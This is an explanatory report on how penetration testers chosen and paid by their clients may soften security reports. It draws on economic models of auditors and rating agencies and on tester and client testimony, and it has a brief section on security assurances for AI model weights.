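# Penetration testers chosen and paid by their clients: commercial incentives and the reliability of security reports

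## How a penetration test is bought, reported and shown to others

A penetration test is a permitted attack on an organisation's computer systems. The organisation (the client) hires an outside firm (the tester), and they agree which systems the tester may attack and for how long. The tester then looks for weaknesses using the methods of a real attacker, and writes a report that describes each weakness, grades it and recommends a fix. Companies and public bodies of all sizes buy these tests, many of them every year. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires penetration tests for businesses that handle card payments.

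The client normally chooses the tester, pays the bill, reads the report first and decides whether to hire the same firm again. This client-pays model makes sense because the client owns the systems and has to repair them. But customers, insurers and regulators often rely on the report too, and the client wants these relying parties to read good news. This may lead to softening, which is any change of wording, omission or lowered grade that makes a report milder than the tester's evidence warrants. The usual remedies are to make clients change testers every few years or to let a regulator assign them, but it is uncertain how often softening happens and how much these remedies help.

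### From the sales call to next year's contract

*Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment* is a survey by Knowles, Baron and McGarr based on interviews with 54 people in and around the British industry. It divides an engagement into the work before the test, the test itself and the work after it. The client has influence in all three phases.

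A penetration test begins with a sales call about what the client needs. *PTP Penetration Testing* (2026), a price list for public-sector buyers from the British firm Pen Test Partners, describes what happens next at that firm. A technical consultant drafts a scope of works, and the client receives a proposal with a duration, a cost, a grade of consultant and perhaps some dates. The client can compare this with rival proposals and ask for changes before deciding whether to sign. By the time it signs, it has settled who will do the work and what they may look at, which are probably the two largest decisions of the engagement.

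The scope of a penetration test is the list of systems the tester may attack. The rules of engagement set the permitted hours and methods, and how far the tester may go once inside. Some limits are sensible, such as a ban on attacks that could crash a hospital's live systems, while others are set for convenience. Either way, the report cannot include weaknesses in systems that nobody tested.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme for firms that test government systems. Its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires a tester who thinks the client has asked for the wrong test to say so and propose another. If the client insists, the tester must record both the advice and the decision in the report. If the client forbids testing of a critical component, the tester must assess it some other way, for instance by comparing its version and patch numbers with known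 vulnerabilities. Outside such schemes, these precautions depend on the contract and the tester's habits.

During the test, the client supplies accounts, documents and sometimes source code, and what it doesn't supply also affects the result. The client may forbid exploitation, which means using a weakness once it has been found. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, quotes a tester who said that most of their firm's clients dislike exploitation.

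The client usually hears the results before it can read them. The testing firm Volkis publishes its staff handbook, and its *Penetration testing engagement guide* tells testers to contact the client every couple of days, to phone when they find something high-risk, and to give a rundown as testing ends, before they start writing in earnest. The report takes a day or two to write and several more to check, and Volkis does not want clients waiting nervously for it. These early conversations also give the client a first chance to argue about a finding before its wording is final.

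The clearest description of the next stage, the draft report, is in misconfig's *Post Engagement*, a set of anonymous course notes. The tester sends the client a report marked DRAFT, the client circulates it, and the two sides usually meet to go through the findings. The client then sends comments, which may include extra evidence or requests for changes, and the tester issues a new version marked FINAL. Many of these comments make the report more accurate. For example, the tester may not know that a second control sits in front of an exposed database. Other comments have less to do with accuracy, such as "Our report was clean last year", which the advisory firm Wolf & Company lists among the objections its staff hear. Volkis allows its testers to ask the client for information that bears on a risk rating, but forbids them to take direction from the client on the rating, which suggests that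 some clients try to give it. A relying party who later receives the FINAL version has no draft to compare it with.

Some of the pressure on testers works against mild reports. Sullivan, in *Why Is This Finding on My Pentest Report*, points out that no consultant wants to hand over an empty report, so testers who find nothing serious tend to write up minor issues and departures from best practice. This makes reports longer, but it does not restore the rating of a serious finding that has been downgraded.

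The fee often falls due around this point. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of a guide that experienced testers wrote for other testers, gives three common arrangements: the full amount within 30 days of the final report, half in advance, or regular instalments. Under the 30-day arrangement, the client still holds the whole fee while it comments on the draft.

After the client makes repairs, the tester can retest and issue a second report that lists each finding as fixed or not fixed. The misconfig notes describe retesting as part of the price of most engagements, but Knowles and colleagues found that it usually costs extra. The client decides which findings to repair and when to call the tester back, and it may leave some weaknesses alone because repairing them would cost more than the risk seems to justify.

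MHCLG, the UK housing ministry, tells its teams in *How to arrange and manage penetration tests* to aim for a test at least every 12 months. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, bought its annual tests and two related security checks on a one-year contract with two optional one-year extensions, worth about £81,000 including tax according to the procurement site Stotles. The client decides whether to grant each extension. PTES tells testers that existing customers are their best source of future work and advises charging them less, since the firm has already paid to win them. Even the NCSC standard requires CHECK firms to collect feedback as evidence that customers are satisfied. Satisfaction is a fair measure of a tester's punctuality and manners, but a much poorer measure of whether the tester reported what the client did not want to hear.

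### What a test costs

Most testers sell days. Pen Test Partners lists £1,200 a day for testing a web application or a network, £1,300 for a government health check under CHECK and £1,500 for hardware, so a ten-day test of a web application comes to £12,000 before tax. Other suppliers to the British public sector charge similar amounts:

- Razorthorn Security's *Cybersecurity Consulting & Testing Pricing Matrix* (2025) gives £900 to £1,150, with volume discounts open to discussion.
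- QinetiQ (2024) set £1,112 for a team member and £1,287 for a team leader for the year to March 2026.
- CSA Cyber's *CSA GCloud 15 Pricing Principles* (2026) starts at £750 for an associate and £950 for a principal.

These are list prices for government buyers, and private clients may pay more or less.

To set a fixed fee, the tester often estimates the days, multiplies by the day rate and quotes the total. The tester then bears the risk that the work takes longer than estimated, since the extra hours bring no extra pay. PTES gives the example of a client who pays $100,000 for tests of one hundred internet addresses, or $1,000 each. If the same client later asks for a test of one business-critical application at $1,000, that single target takes far more work. A firm that undercharges has a motive to do less than a complete job, which can make its report less thorough even if nobody alters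 a finding.

Subscriptions are a third model. CSA Cyber sells its vulnerability services by the year and charges for each computer, server or web application. Synack's *How to Evaluate a Penetration Testing Vendor* says that some vendors price by the application, by prepaid credits or by the number of AI test runs, which makes proposals hard to compare.

### Severity ratings and CVSS

Each weakness in a report carries a severity rating, usually critical, high, medium, low or informational. Many testers start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for turning a few judgements into a score from 0 to 10. These judgements include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker first needs an account or a user's unwitting help, and how badly an attack would damage the system's secrecy, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a score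 of 9.0 or more counts as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 as low. A flaw that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a system, with no login, no special conditions and no help from a user, scores 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account first, that single change lowers the score to 8.8 and the rating from critical to high.

The CVSS base score does not reflect a client's circumstances. A flaw on a server that holds nothing of value matters less than the same flaw on a payroll system, so NCSC tells testers to combine the score with the likely impact on the client and any other controls in place. The adjustment is reasonable, but it depends on facts that the client knows better than the tester does, so the client can try to persuade the tester to change the grade. NCSC requires the tester to explain any reduction in severity. British government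 guidance for public bodies, *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance*, also asks for CVSS base scores where possible, so a reader can compare the unadjusted score with the adjusted grade.

### The full report, the summary and the attestation letter

The full report contains every finding, the machines affected and enough detail for a skilled reader to repeat the attack. An attacker could use it, so clients have reason to guard it. Their engineers and security managers work from it, auditors may read it, and some of the clients' customers see it as well. *Misinterpreted*, by the American testing firm Include Security, lists those customers among the report's intended readers, along with the firm's own staff, who consult the old report before the next test.

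The executive summary is a page or two for people without technical training. Volkis tells its testers to write it so that the client can detach it, because it is the part that most people read. It goes to senior managers, and Provecore (2026), a vendor, notes that the security teams of prospective customers often ask for a summary. The CHECK standard puts the client's restrictions on the test in the preliminaries, after the executive summary, so someone who receives only the summary may not learn what the tester was not allowed to try, even if it describes the worst thing the tester achieved.

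An attestation letter is even shorter. In it, the tester states that a test took place, and the client can show it to outsiders in place of the report. Some letters also confirm that repairs have passed a retest. Provecore lists such a letter among the things a client needs for SOC 2, a widely used auditor's report on how a service company protects its customers' data. Systems Digest's *How to Choose a UK Pen Testing Company (A Practical Buyer's Guide)* advises buyers to check that the final attestation comes only after the retest. These guides are evidence of custom, not of any rule. A letter written before the retest can be accurate even if a critical weakness has not been fixed.

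### Tests for repair and tests for show

Whether a client gains from a report that understates its weaknesses depends on who the report is for. A client that wants to find and fix its own weaknesses loses, because a problem the report plays down is likely to stay unfixed. If the client needs the report to satisfy a customer or an auditor, it gains as soon as it closes the sale or passes the audit, while any harm comes later and falls partly on other people.

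Metula (2024), in *We Don’t Need a Pentest. You Won’t Find Anything*, calls tests bought to meet a requirement and tests bought to find weaknesses "two different products" under one title. Metula, who runs a testing company, had met a client who boasted of a clean result from a month before, but had ordered that test from a generic vendor because a customer required a report. Another testing firm, Praetorian, warns that companies needing a test for a card-industry audit or an insurer choose on price and take whoever can deliver before the deadline. Both firms sell the more thorough kind of test and have an interest in criticizing the other kind, but buyers' motives do differ.

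One test often serves both purposes. For example, a software company's engineers may work through the full report in spring, and its sales staff may send the summary to a bank in autumn. Include Security's post opens with a client who has just received a report, cannot show it to customers and wants a "clean" one. Computerworld covered a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON in which a former security chief proposed that the tester either tell her informally what is wrong and leave it out of the document for the compliance auditor, or write two reports, one detailed and one vague. Testers in the audience objected that this came close to lying to auditors.

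Include Security recommends an honest way to serve both the client and outside readers. The client repairs the weaknesses, pays for a retest and shows outsiders the second report, where a list of closed findings is better evidence of care than a report with no findings. This works when repairs are cheap and the deadline is some way off. But a single high-risk finding can be a design flaw that takes a complete rebuild to remove. A client with an audit next week cannot repair such a flaw in time, so it can only argue about the grade, the wording and the scope.

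A report with few findings may mean that the system is strong, or that the scope was narrow, the time short or the tester weak. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and even buyers struggle to. In a survey of more than a hundred security professionals for tl;dr sec's *Buying Security*, buyers had more confidence in the quality of the average vendor than sellers did.

### What accreditation covers

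Accreditation is meant to help clients avoid weak testers. CREST, a not-for-profit industry body, examines individual testers and approves firms on their procedures, methods, staff vetting and handling of information. NCSC's CHECK scheme does a similar job for the British government, public bodies and critical infrastructure, and NCSC also samples member firms' reports. Its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide* (2024) urges clients to treat the test as a means of improvement and not as a "tick-box exercise". Approval is evidence that a tester is competent, but the client still picks a firm from the approved list, negotiates the scope and pays.

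### Why this matters for model weights

When an AI developer says its model weights are safe, customers, governments and the public have no lawful way to check. They depend on the developer's word and on whatever tests it has commissioned. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer has a strong motive to want the truth, since a thief might be a competitor, and that should make softened findings less likely. But the same test may also have to support a public assurance, perhaps by a launch date, and if criminals or a hostile state stole the weights, much of the damage would fall on people who had no part in choosing the tester. The developer could truthfully announce that an independent firm had tested its security even if the scope had left out the servers that hold the weights, or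 a finding's rating had dropped from high to medium between the draft and the final report.

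## What economic models predict when the client picks the tester

Economists have mostly studied inspectors paid by their clients in company auditing and credit rating. Some of their models predict that inspectors will report honestly because a damaged reputation would lose them more money than any one contract is worth, while others predict that inspectors will soften their reports because the next fee is coming soon and they are unlikely to be caught. Both predictions follow logically from the models' assumptions, but those assumptions differ. Applying the models to penetration testing requires judging how much clients mind a harsh report and how often anyone discovers a soft one, and good figures for either are hard to find.

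### Reputation as a reason for honesty

If a client wants to find and fix its security flaws and the tester misses a serious one, next year's tester or a criminal may find it. The client then has good reason to drop the first tester and tell others why. Testers who want repeat business from such a client therefore have a reason to be accurate, because they can keep the client only by continuing to find flaws.

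Relying parties can add to the pressure. If a bank has learned that one testing firm's reports are dependable, a software company with strong systems would gain by hiring that firm, even at a higher price, because the bank will believe the result. *Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2014) makes a similar argument about credit ratings. In its model, ratings stay valuable even when the rated organisations pay for them, contrary to the usual complaint, and the agencies' concern for their reputation keeps the ratings sound.

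DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that large audit firms would do better audits than small ones, even if both had the same technical ability. An auditor who already knows a client's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a little extra, called a quasi-rent, on every client it keeps. The client can take this away by leaving, which gives it some power over the auditor. But the auditor may also lose the quasi-rents from its other clients if they learn that it kept quiet about a problem. A large firm has more to lose in this way than a small one, so it has a stronger reason to report problems.

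Penetration testers earn quasi-rents too, because by the second year a tester knows the client's network and staff and has the old report to work from. If DeAngelo's argument holds for them, a client should have the most influence over a small firm that gets half its income from that client, and the least over a large firm with hundreds of clients.

One weakness of the argument is that individuals write the reports, and they may not care about the firm's whole client list. An account manager on commission can have far more at stake in one client than the firm has, as may the lead consultant on the firm's largest account.

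### What a harsh report costs the tester

An invented example gives a sense of the sums involved. A tester earns a margin of £20,000 a year from a client, after paying for the work. The client normally renews with a probability of 85%. The tester values a pound next year at 90p today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. Let V be the value of the client at the start of a year in which the tester has the contract. V consists of this year's margin plus an 85% chance of having the same thing again a year later:

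V = £20,000 + 0.9 × 0.85 × V

This gives V = £20,000 ÷ 0.235, or about £85,100.

If the tester finds something serious and reports it in full, the chance of the next renewal drops from 85% to 55%. If the client stays, the chance returns to 85% for later renewals. A client retained in a year's time is worth £85,100 at that point, so the 30-point drop costs the tester 0.9 × 0.30 × £85,100, or about £23,000 in today's money, which is more than a whole year's margin.

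Softening the report avoids this loss, but someone may find out. If that happens 2% of the time, exposure has to cost the tester more than £23,000 ÷ 0.02, or about £1.15 million, before honest reporting is more profitable.

Each of the tester's other clients adds about £65,000 in future business to DeAngelo's deposit, excluding the current year's margin. If all of them would leave after an exposure, the tester needs about 18 before the threat of losing them deters it. If only one in five would leave, it needs about 88. Many specialist testing firms are probably too small to have that many.

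The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Renewal chance after a harsh report | Expected loss to the tester | Cost of exposure needed, if 2% of softened reports come to light | Cost of exposure needed, if 10% come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | £23,000 | £1.15 million | £230,000 |
| 70% | £11,500 | £574,000 | £115,000 |
| 80% | £3,800 | £191,000 | £38,000 |
| 85% (no change) | nothing | nothing | nothing |

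The last row describes a client that doesn't mind harsh reports. If a client renews more often after a harsh report, softening the report loses the tester money even if nobody would discover it. So the first column matters most, and its values surely differ between clients who want to fix their systems and clients who want a document to show.

The calculation also assumes that the tester cares only about money. Many testers would refuse to soften a finding at any price. A model of this kind can estimate how much money their honesty costs them, but not how many such testers there are.

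### A model of the same choice in credit rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models this trade-off for credit rating agencies. These agencies grade bonds and other investments by the risk of default, and they earn most of their income from the issuers who sell them.

In the model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. Good investments never default and bad ones sometimes do. The agency posts a fee, examines the investment and receives a signal of its quality that is right more often than chance. It then shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer wants to buy a bad rating, since it would lower the price investors will pay. The agency therefore collects its fee only when it proposes a good rating.

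Suppose the signal is bad. Let e be the probability that the signal is right, p the probability that a bad investment defaults, and R the value of the agency's future business. The agency gives a good rating anyway if

fee > e × p × R

The right-hand side is the expected cost of lying. The lie is exposed only if the investment really is bad and then defaults. For example, if signals are right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, the chance of exposure is 20%. The agency would then lie for any fee worth more than a fifth of its future business.

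Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". When the model is applied to penetration testing, a breach takes the place of a default, but it shows much less clearly whether the tester lied. The intruder may have used a different flaw from the one the tester played down, and the client may never notice the intrusion. Even if it does, the draft report is confidential, and the client that asked for the softer wording is unlikely to publish it. The chance of exposure is probably much lower than in the model, so reputation should restrain testers less.

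Payment also differs, this time in a way that encourages honesty. A client normally owes the tester its fee whatever the report contains, while the issuer in the model pays only for a rating it likes. But the prospect of next year's contract can have the same effect as a conditional fee. Bolton and colleagues find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it repeat or large business.

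The model also distinguishes sophisticated investors, who allow for the agency's motives, from trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Inflating ratings is more profitable when more investors are trusting. In penetration testing, the trusting reader is a purchasing officer who receives an attestation letter and marks the requirement as met. A more sophisticated reader asks which systems the tester was allowed to attack and whether anyone checked the repairs. If most readers asked such questions, a lenient report would be worth less to the client, who would have less reason to press for one.

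Bolton and colleagues also expect ratings inflation to rise in good times, when defaults are rare and investors careless, and they cite studies of mortgage-backed securities in the American housing boom that fit this. In a two-period version of their model, the agency always inflates ratings in the last period, because it has no future profits to protect, and inflates them in the first if future profits matter less to it than present ones. A testing firm whose owners plan to sell or leave the business may have similar incentives.

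A long record of accuracy gives a relying party some assurance, but it doesn't guarantee that the next report will be accurate. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to collect fees for inflated ratings. They also cite the downfall of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to show how severe the punishment can be. Andersen was one of the largest audit firms in the world, so by DeAngelo's reasoning it had one of the largest deposits to lose, yet the threat of losing it was not enough to keep its audits reliable.

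### Shopping for a mild report

A client that can choose among several testers can get a mild report even from an honest one. Economists call this shopping. Bolton and colleagues compare a market with one truthful rating agency to a market with two. In their model, the market with two does worse because an issuer with one good rating and one bad rating hides the bad one, and trusting investors overpay. Two truthful agencies are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The best outcome comes from a rule that makes every issuer buy ratings from both agencies, because the issuer can then no longer hide one of the reports.

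In Skreta and Veldkamp's (2009) model, credit rating agencies never lie, but issuers can still mislead trusting investors by getting several ratings and publishing only the best. The problem gets worse as ratings become less precise, because issuers have a wider range to choose from. This should worry anyone who relies on penetration tests, because grading a flaw takes a lot of judgement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a flaw deserves a high rating, but each honest tester has a 30% chance of calling it medium. A client that buys one test has a 30% chance of getting the milder rating. If it buys two independent tests and shows only the milder result, the chance rises to 51%, and with three tests it rises to 66%.

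Few clients are likely to shop in exactly this way, since a ten-day test costs about £12,000. It is cheaper to replace a harsh tester at the end of the year, or to collect several proposals before signing and accept the one with the narrowest scope. The second method also leaves the client with no unwelcome report to hide.

Bolton and colleagues also summarise a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which sellers can choose between strict and easy certifiers. If outsiders can't see a failure, a seller may try a strict certifier first and turn to an easier one after failing. A software company could do the same with a respected testing firm and a cheap one. Its customers would see the cheap firm's report but couldn't tell that there had been an earlier test.

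Bolton and colleagues propose payment in advance, compulsory disclosure of every rating and official oversight of the agencies' methods. In their model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, and disclosure ends ratings shopping. They add oversight because an agency that has already been paid, and whose effort nobody can observe, will do as little work as possible. Issuers foresee this and stop buying ratings.

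Advance payment and disclosure would help less in penetration testing. Some testers already take half the fee in advance, but they can still lose the next contract if they displease the client. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings can bring back the incentive that advance payment removes. Disclosure would stop clients from hiding finished reports but not from choosing a narrow scope, and publishing full reports would help attackers. Proposals for penetration testing therefore usually try to limit the client's choice of tester, through rotation or assignment.

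### How lenient firms gain ground without dishonesty

Reports can also become milder across a whole market even if no tester changes how it grades. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are two kinds of testing firm. In doubtful cases, strict firms give the higher grade and lenient firms the lower, and both sincerely believe they are right. Strict firms lose 30% of their clients each year and lenient firms lose 10%. Clients who leave pick their next tester at random, with an even chance of either kind.

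If L is the share of clients with lenient firms this year, the share next year is

0.9 × L + 0.5 × (0.1 × L + 0.3 × (1 − L)) = 0.8 × L + 0.15

Each year, the lenient firms keep 90% of their own clients and gain half of all clients who switch. If they start with half the market, their share rises to 55% after one year, 59% after two and about 67% after five, and eventually settles at 75%. This long-run share depends only on the two loss rates. It equals the strict firms' rate divided by the sum of both, or 30 ÷ 40.

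Clients in this example leave strict testers more often than lenient ones, perhaps because the meetings were unpleasant or the repairs expensive, but they don't look for a lenient tester when they switch. If they did prefer lenient firms, and chose them 70% of the time, the long-run share of clients with lenient testers would be 87.5%.

The same arithmetic can also favor strict firms. Clients who want their flaws found may leave lenient firms faster than strict ones, which would give strict firms most of the market. Both processes may well happen at once, with clients who want to fix their flaws gathering at strict firms and those who want a favorable report to show others gathering at lenient ones. Relying parties mostly read reports commissioned to be shown to others, so they could see milder reports than the average tester writes, even if the trade as a whole were getting stricter.

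The right remedy depends on whether testers soften reports to keep clients or clients choose testers who are already lenient. In the first case, weakening the link between a report and future fees should make each tester harsher, but in the second it would not change how any firm reports. Rotation might then help a little by moving clients out of lenient firms, though a client could choose another lenient one unless testers were assigned at random.

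### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Often the buyer does not know which testers are strict, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers offer a price that suits a car of average quality. Owners of good cars find this too low and withdraw them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners withdraw more of the better cars.

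In an invented example, a thorough penetration test costs the tester £12,000 to carry out and is worth £15,000 to the client. A shallow test costs £4,000 and is worth £5,000. Clients can't tell which they are getting, and at first half of the tests are thorough, so a client will pay at most £10,000, the average of £15,000 and £5,000. At that price a thorough tester loses £2,000 on every job and either stops being thorough or goes out of business. Once clients realise that only shallow tests are left, they pay no more than £5,000, although many of them would gladly pay £13,000 for a thorough test if they could be sure of getting one.

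The security researchers Anderson and Moore apply this kind of reasoning to security products. They write that most users can't distinguish good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for making their code stronger. They also write that some official evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than products picked at random. In the tl;dr sec survey, sellers had a lower opinion of the average vendor than buyers did, which also fits a market where sellers know something that buyers don't.

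The market for penetration tests has not collapsed, however, and some firms charge more for thorough work. Clients have ways to learn about quality that someone buying a used car from a stranger lacks. They can ask other clients, read sample reports or insist on named consultants. A determined client can also plant a flaw and see whether the tester finds it. A client's customer who receives only an attestation letter can't make any of these checks.

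*Security Audits Revisited* (Böhme, 2012) examines when a security audit is informative. For someone relying on a clean report, simple probability gives part of the answer. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw, and a competent tester finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. For a reader who knows nothing else about a system, a clean report from an honest tester lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to about 17%. If testers soften half of their serious findings, a clean report lowers it only to about 38%. If they soften all of them, every system gets a clean report and the chance stays at 50%.

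An unskilled tester has much the same effect on the reader as one who softens findings. A tester who honestly reports everything but finds only 40% of serious flaws also leaves the chance of a serious flaw at about 38%. So a relying party can't tell from the reports alone whether the tester lacks skill or independence, and the two problems need different remedies. Training and examinations improve skill, but they do little about a tester who finds a flaw and leaves it out of the report.

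Companies with strong systems also lose by this, because their clean reports look the same as other companies'. They therefore have a reason to pay for more convincing evidence, such as a stricter tester or a report with the scope on its first page. This incentive is the best hope for market discipline, but it depends on customers noticing the difference.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Some testers gain by exaggerating security problems, most obviously firms that also sell repairs. Ke, Hui and Yue's *Information Security as a Credence Good* discusses companies that manage other organisations' security for a fee. Such a company knows far more about its client's weaknesses than the client does, and it can use this advantage to give a false diagnosis. A credence good is one whose buyer can't judge how much of it they needed, even afterwards. For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car runs,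 but not whether it needed the new part.

The prospect of repair work encourages a tester to write a harsh report, while the prospect of renewal discourages it. In the example above, a harsh report cost the tester £23,000 in expected future business. If the same report raises its chance of winning a repair contract by 40 percentage points, the contract needs a margin of about £57,000 to offset that loss. A large firm that sells rebuilding projects alongside tests might earn that much, but a specialist that sells only tests has no repair income to offset the lost renewal.

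Testers may also exaggerate to look thorough, by padding a thin report with minor issues or grading a medium finding as high. The temptation is probably strongest in a tester's first year with a client, when the tester wants to show that it is better than the previous one. A new tester's harsher report may therefore partly reflect salesmanship as well as a fresh perspective, which complicates the case for rotating testers.

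Exaggeration is easier to catch than softening. A tester who calls a flaw serious has to describe it, and the client's engineers can then test it themselves and object to the draft. Nobody on the client's side has the same motive to object that a severity grade is too low, and nobody can check a finding that the tester left out. Reviewing the draft therefore removes more exaggeration than softening, so the final report is likely to be milder on balance, even if the tester was equally tempted to exaggerate and to soften.

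Both kinds of distortion can appear in one report. A tester might rate trivial issues as medium to make the report longer, and lower a critical finding to medium to avoid conflict with the client. The average severity could then be about right even though the most important rating was wrong. Following individual findings is therefore a better way to detect softening than looking at averages.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

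The drafts would be the best place to look. If testers soften reports to protect future fees, grades should fall between the draft and the final version even when the client has supplied no new evidence, and they should fall most for the clients who bring in the most money. Shopping and sorting don't produce this pattern, because each tester writes what it believes and the client acts before or after the test. But a tester who expects an argument may soften a finding before the client sees it, and only the tester's working notes would show that.

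Comparing one tester's reports for different payers would also help show why it is lenient. A firm that softens its findings for money should grade the same flaw more harshly when a regulator or a prospective customer hires it, while a firm that believes lenient grades are correct should give the same grade whoever pays. Experiments in other trades have changed who chose and paid the inspector, and they come closer to this comparison than anything available for penetration testing.

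If the market disciplines testers, clients who want to repair their systems should stay with testers who give them bad news and leave testers who miss things. Clients who only want a report to show others may do the reverse. To test this, a study would have to separate the two groups, perhaps by asking whether the client had promised the report to anyone. If even the first group tended to leave after bad news, market discipline would be weak. Records of how long clients stay with a tester are less helpful on their own, because reports should grow milder over the years anyway as clients repair their systems.

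DeAngelo's argument implies that large firms will report more fully than equally skilled small ones. To test this, a researcher could have firms of different sizes examine copies of one system with known flaws, each believing that an ordinary client had hired it. The researcher would then compare each firm's notes with its report to distinguish flaws the firm missed from flaws it found but didn't report.

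The CVSS base score is a convenient baseline for checking whether firms that sell repairs exaggerate severity, since it leaves out the client's circumstances. If these firms raise their final grades above the base score more often than firms that sell only tests, and their clients' circumstances don't explain the difference, exaggeration is a likely reason. The check works less well where testers have also skewed the judgements that go into the base score.

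Later events can also provide evidence. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, suggests checking auditors against incident reports and the results of independent tests. For penetration testers, this would mean checking after a breach whether the tester had reported the flaw and how they had graded it. One such case proves little, since even a good tester misses things in ten days. A firm would be harder to excuse if its clients repeatedly suffered breaches through flaws it had graded as low.

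## How a draft report is softened: testimony from testers and clients

Testing firms and their clients keep draft reports confidential, so most of the evidence on softening is testimony. Some testers and clients have talked to academic interviewers, and several testing firms have written publicly about clients who dispute their findings. Many of these firms were also advertising to future customers.

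### The Lancaster and BSI interviews

Knowles and colleagues interviewed 54 people for Lancaster University and BSI, the British standards body. Of these, 32 worked for testing firms, 15 for client organisations and 7 for government departments, accreditation bodies and similar organisations. The clients ranged from businesses with fewer than ten employees to organisations with more than a thousand, and five of the 15 interviewees worked in local government. The first results came out in May 2015, and a longer version appeared in the journal *Computers & Security* in 2016. Parts of the study are now out of date. For example, testers still used version 2 of CVSS, and CHECK was run by CESG, the government body whose work NCSC later took over. The researchers wanted to know whether the trade needed new standards, so complaints about clients came up only incidentally.

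Some testers thought their clients did not care how good the test was. One said that clients want "a tick in the box and resent any issues found". The remark came up among complaints about clients who choose on price, and testers compete for those clients' money, so it is hardly neutral. It does fit the distinction between tests meant to help fix problems and tests done for show.

Public bodies needed a CHECK test to join the network that connects them. Several interviewees who bought these tests believed that their peers were deliberately narrowing the scope because a bad result could bring penalties, and two CHECK testers had heard of this too. All of this is second-hand, since nobody admitted to doing it, and several people may have been repeating one story.

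One client wanted a wide scope because a single broad test costs less than a compulsory test of some systems and a voluntary test of the rest. But it also had an incentive to narrow the scope, because a wider test would probably find more and make the organisation look worse than peers that had tested less. Official guidance on scope had only two pages of content, which left plenty of room for a narrow reading.

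Scoring was inconsistent too. Testers complained that CVSS often failed to reflect real risks, so many firms used their own scales, such as high/medium/low ratings, ease of attack, adapted versions of CVSS, or a grid combining several measures. Clients found it hard to compare results between firms or from year to year, but most testers strongly opposed a compulsory scoring system because they saw their own judgement as part of what they sold. Some suggested that clients ask for the unmodified CVSS score alongside the firm's own grade.

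The journal version has more on what clients negotiate. Some tests include social engineering, in which testers try to trick staff into giving them access. The testers research the organisation and propose people to target, but several firms told Knowles and colleagues that the client then sends back a different list. The client might, for instance, replace a senior executive with someone more junior. Some clients forbid the tester to exploit a flaw but supply a login so that the test can continue as if the attack had worked. This is a sensible compromise if the report explains it. Two testers had also felt pressure to disclose more to the client, by naming the employees they had fooled.

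Neither version describes a client persuading a tester to remove or downgrade a finding. Perhaps this seldom happened, or the subject did not come up, or testers preferred not to discuss it with researchers working for the national standards body.

### Why one report can matter to many customers

A decade later, *No Silver Bullet* (2025) asked small and medium-sized Danish companies how they show business customers that their software is secure. Common answers included test reports and audit reports. One interviewee said that a customer who asked for a penetration test would get the newest existing report, but could run its own test after giving notice. Reusing a report avoids paying for another expensive test, but an awkward finding can then come up in every sales conversation until the next test, so the company has a good reason to go through the draft line by line.

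*What happens to a security-assessment finding?* (Eargle, 2022) describes the same wish from the tester's side. Eargle, who had left a career teaching cybersecurity management to become a consultant, found that many clients wanted a clean bill of health, like a child who needs to pass a medical before summer camp. One client's internal rules could block an app's launch until its developers had dealt with every high and critical finding. The retest report began with a table of only those findings, most of them crossed out. Under such a rule, downgrading a finding from high to medium means it no longer has to be fixed before launch.

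### Removing a finding

The simplest way to soften a report is to remove a finding. In HackerNoon's *A Guide to Escalation Handling*, an author at a testing provider writes that the firm "often" gets requests to remove findings, even ones that are in scope and confirmed by its testers. The author calls these requests unethical and says that testers should refuse them. Removal is fair if the finding is out of scope, if it poses no risk, or if the testers can observe another control that already deals with it. The client has to supply the proof, and its word that a firewall would stop the attack is not enough.

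Sullivan, who works for the American testing firm TrustedSec, takes a more relaxed view. The firm routinely leaves out issues the client already knows about, moves them to an appendix or marks them as informational. Sullivan recommends settling such matters in the first call, but says the firm can also adjust findings afterwards if they seem excessive. This does less harm to the client's engineers, who already know about the problem, than to a customer who reads the report, since attackers can use a known weakness as easily as an unknown one. If the two sides agree on an omission before the test, the finding never enters the draft, so comparing drafts with final reports would not reveal it.

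Some findings are too uncertain to keep as they stand. Eargle gives the example of an order form that seems to accept any price the customer types in, though the tester cannot see what the shop actually charges. If the client says in the report meeting that its server ignores the typed price, the tester closes the finding with a note that records the client's statement. Eargle's firm did the same at the retest when it could not check a repair itself. The note makes this fair, because readers would otherwise assume that the tester had checked.

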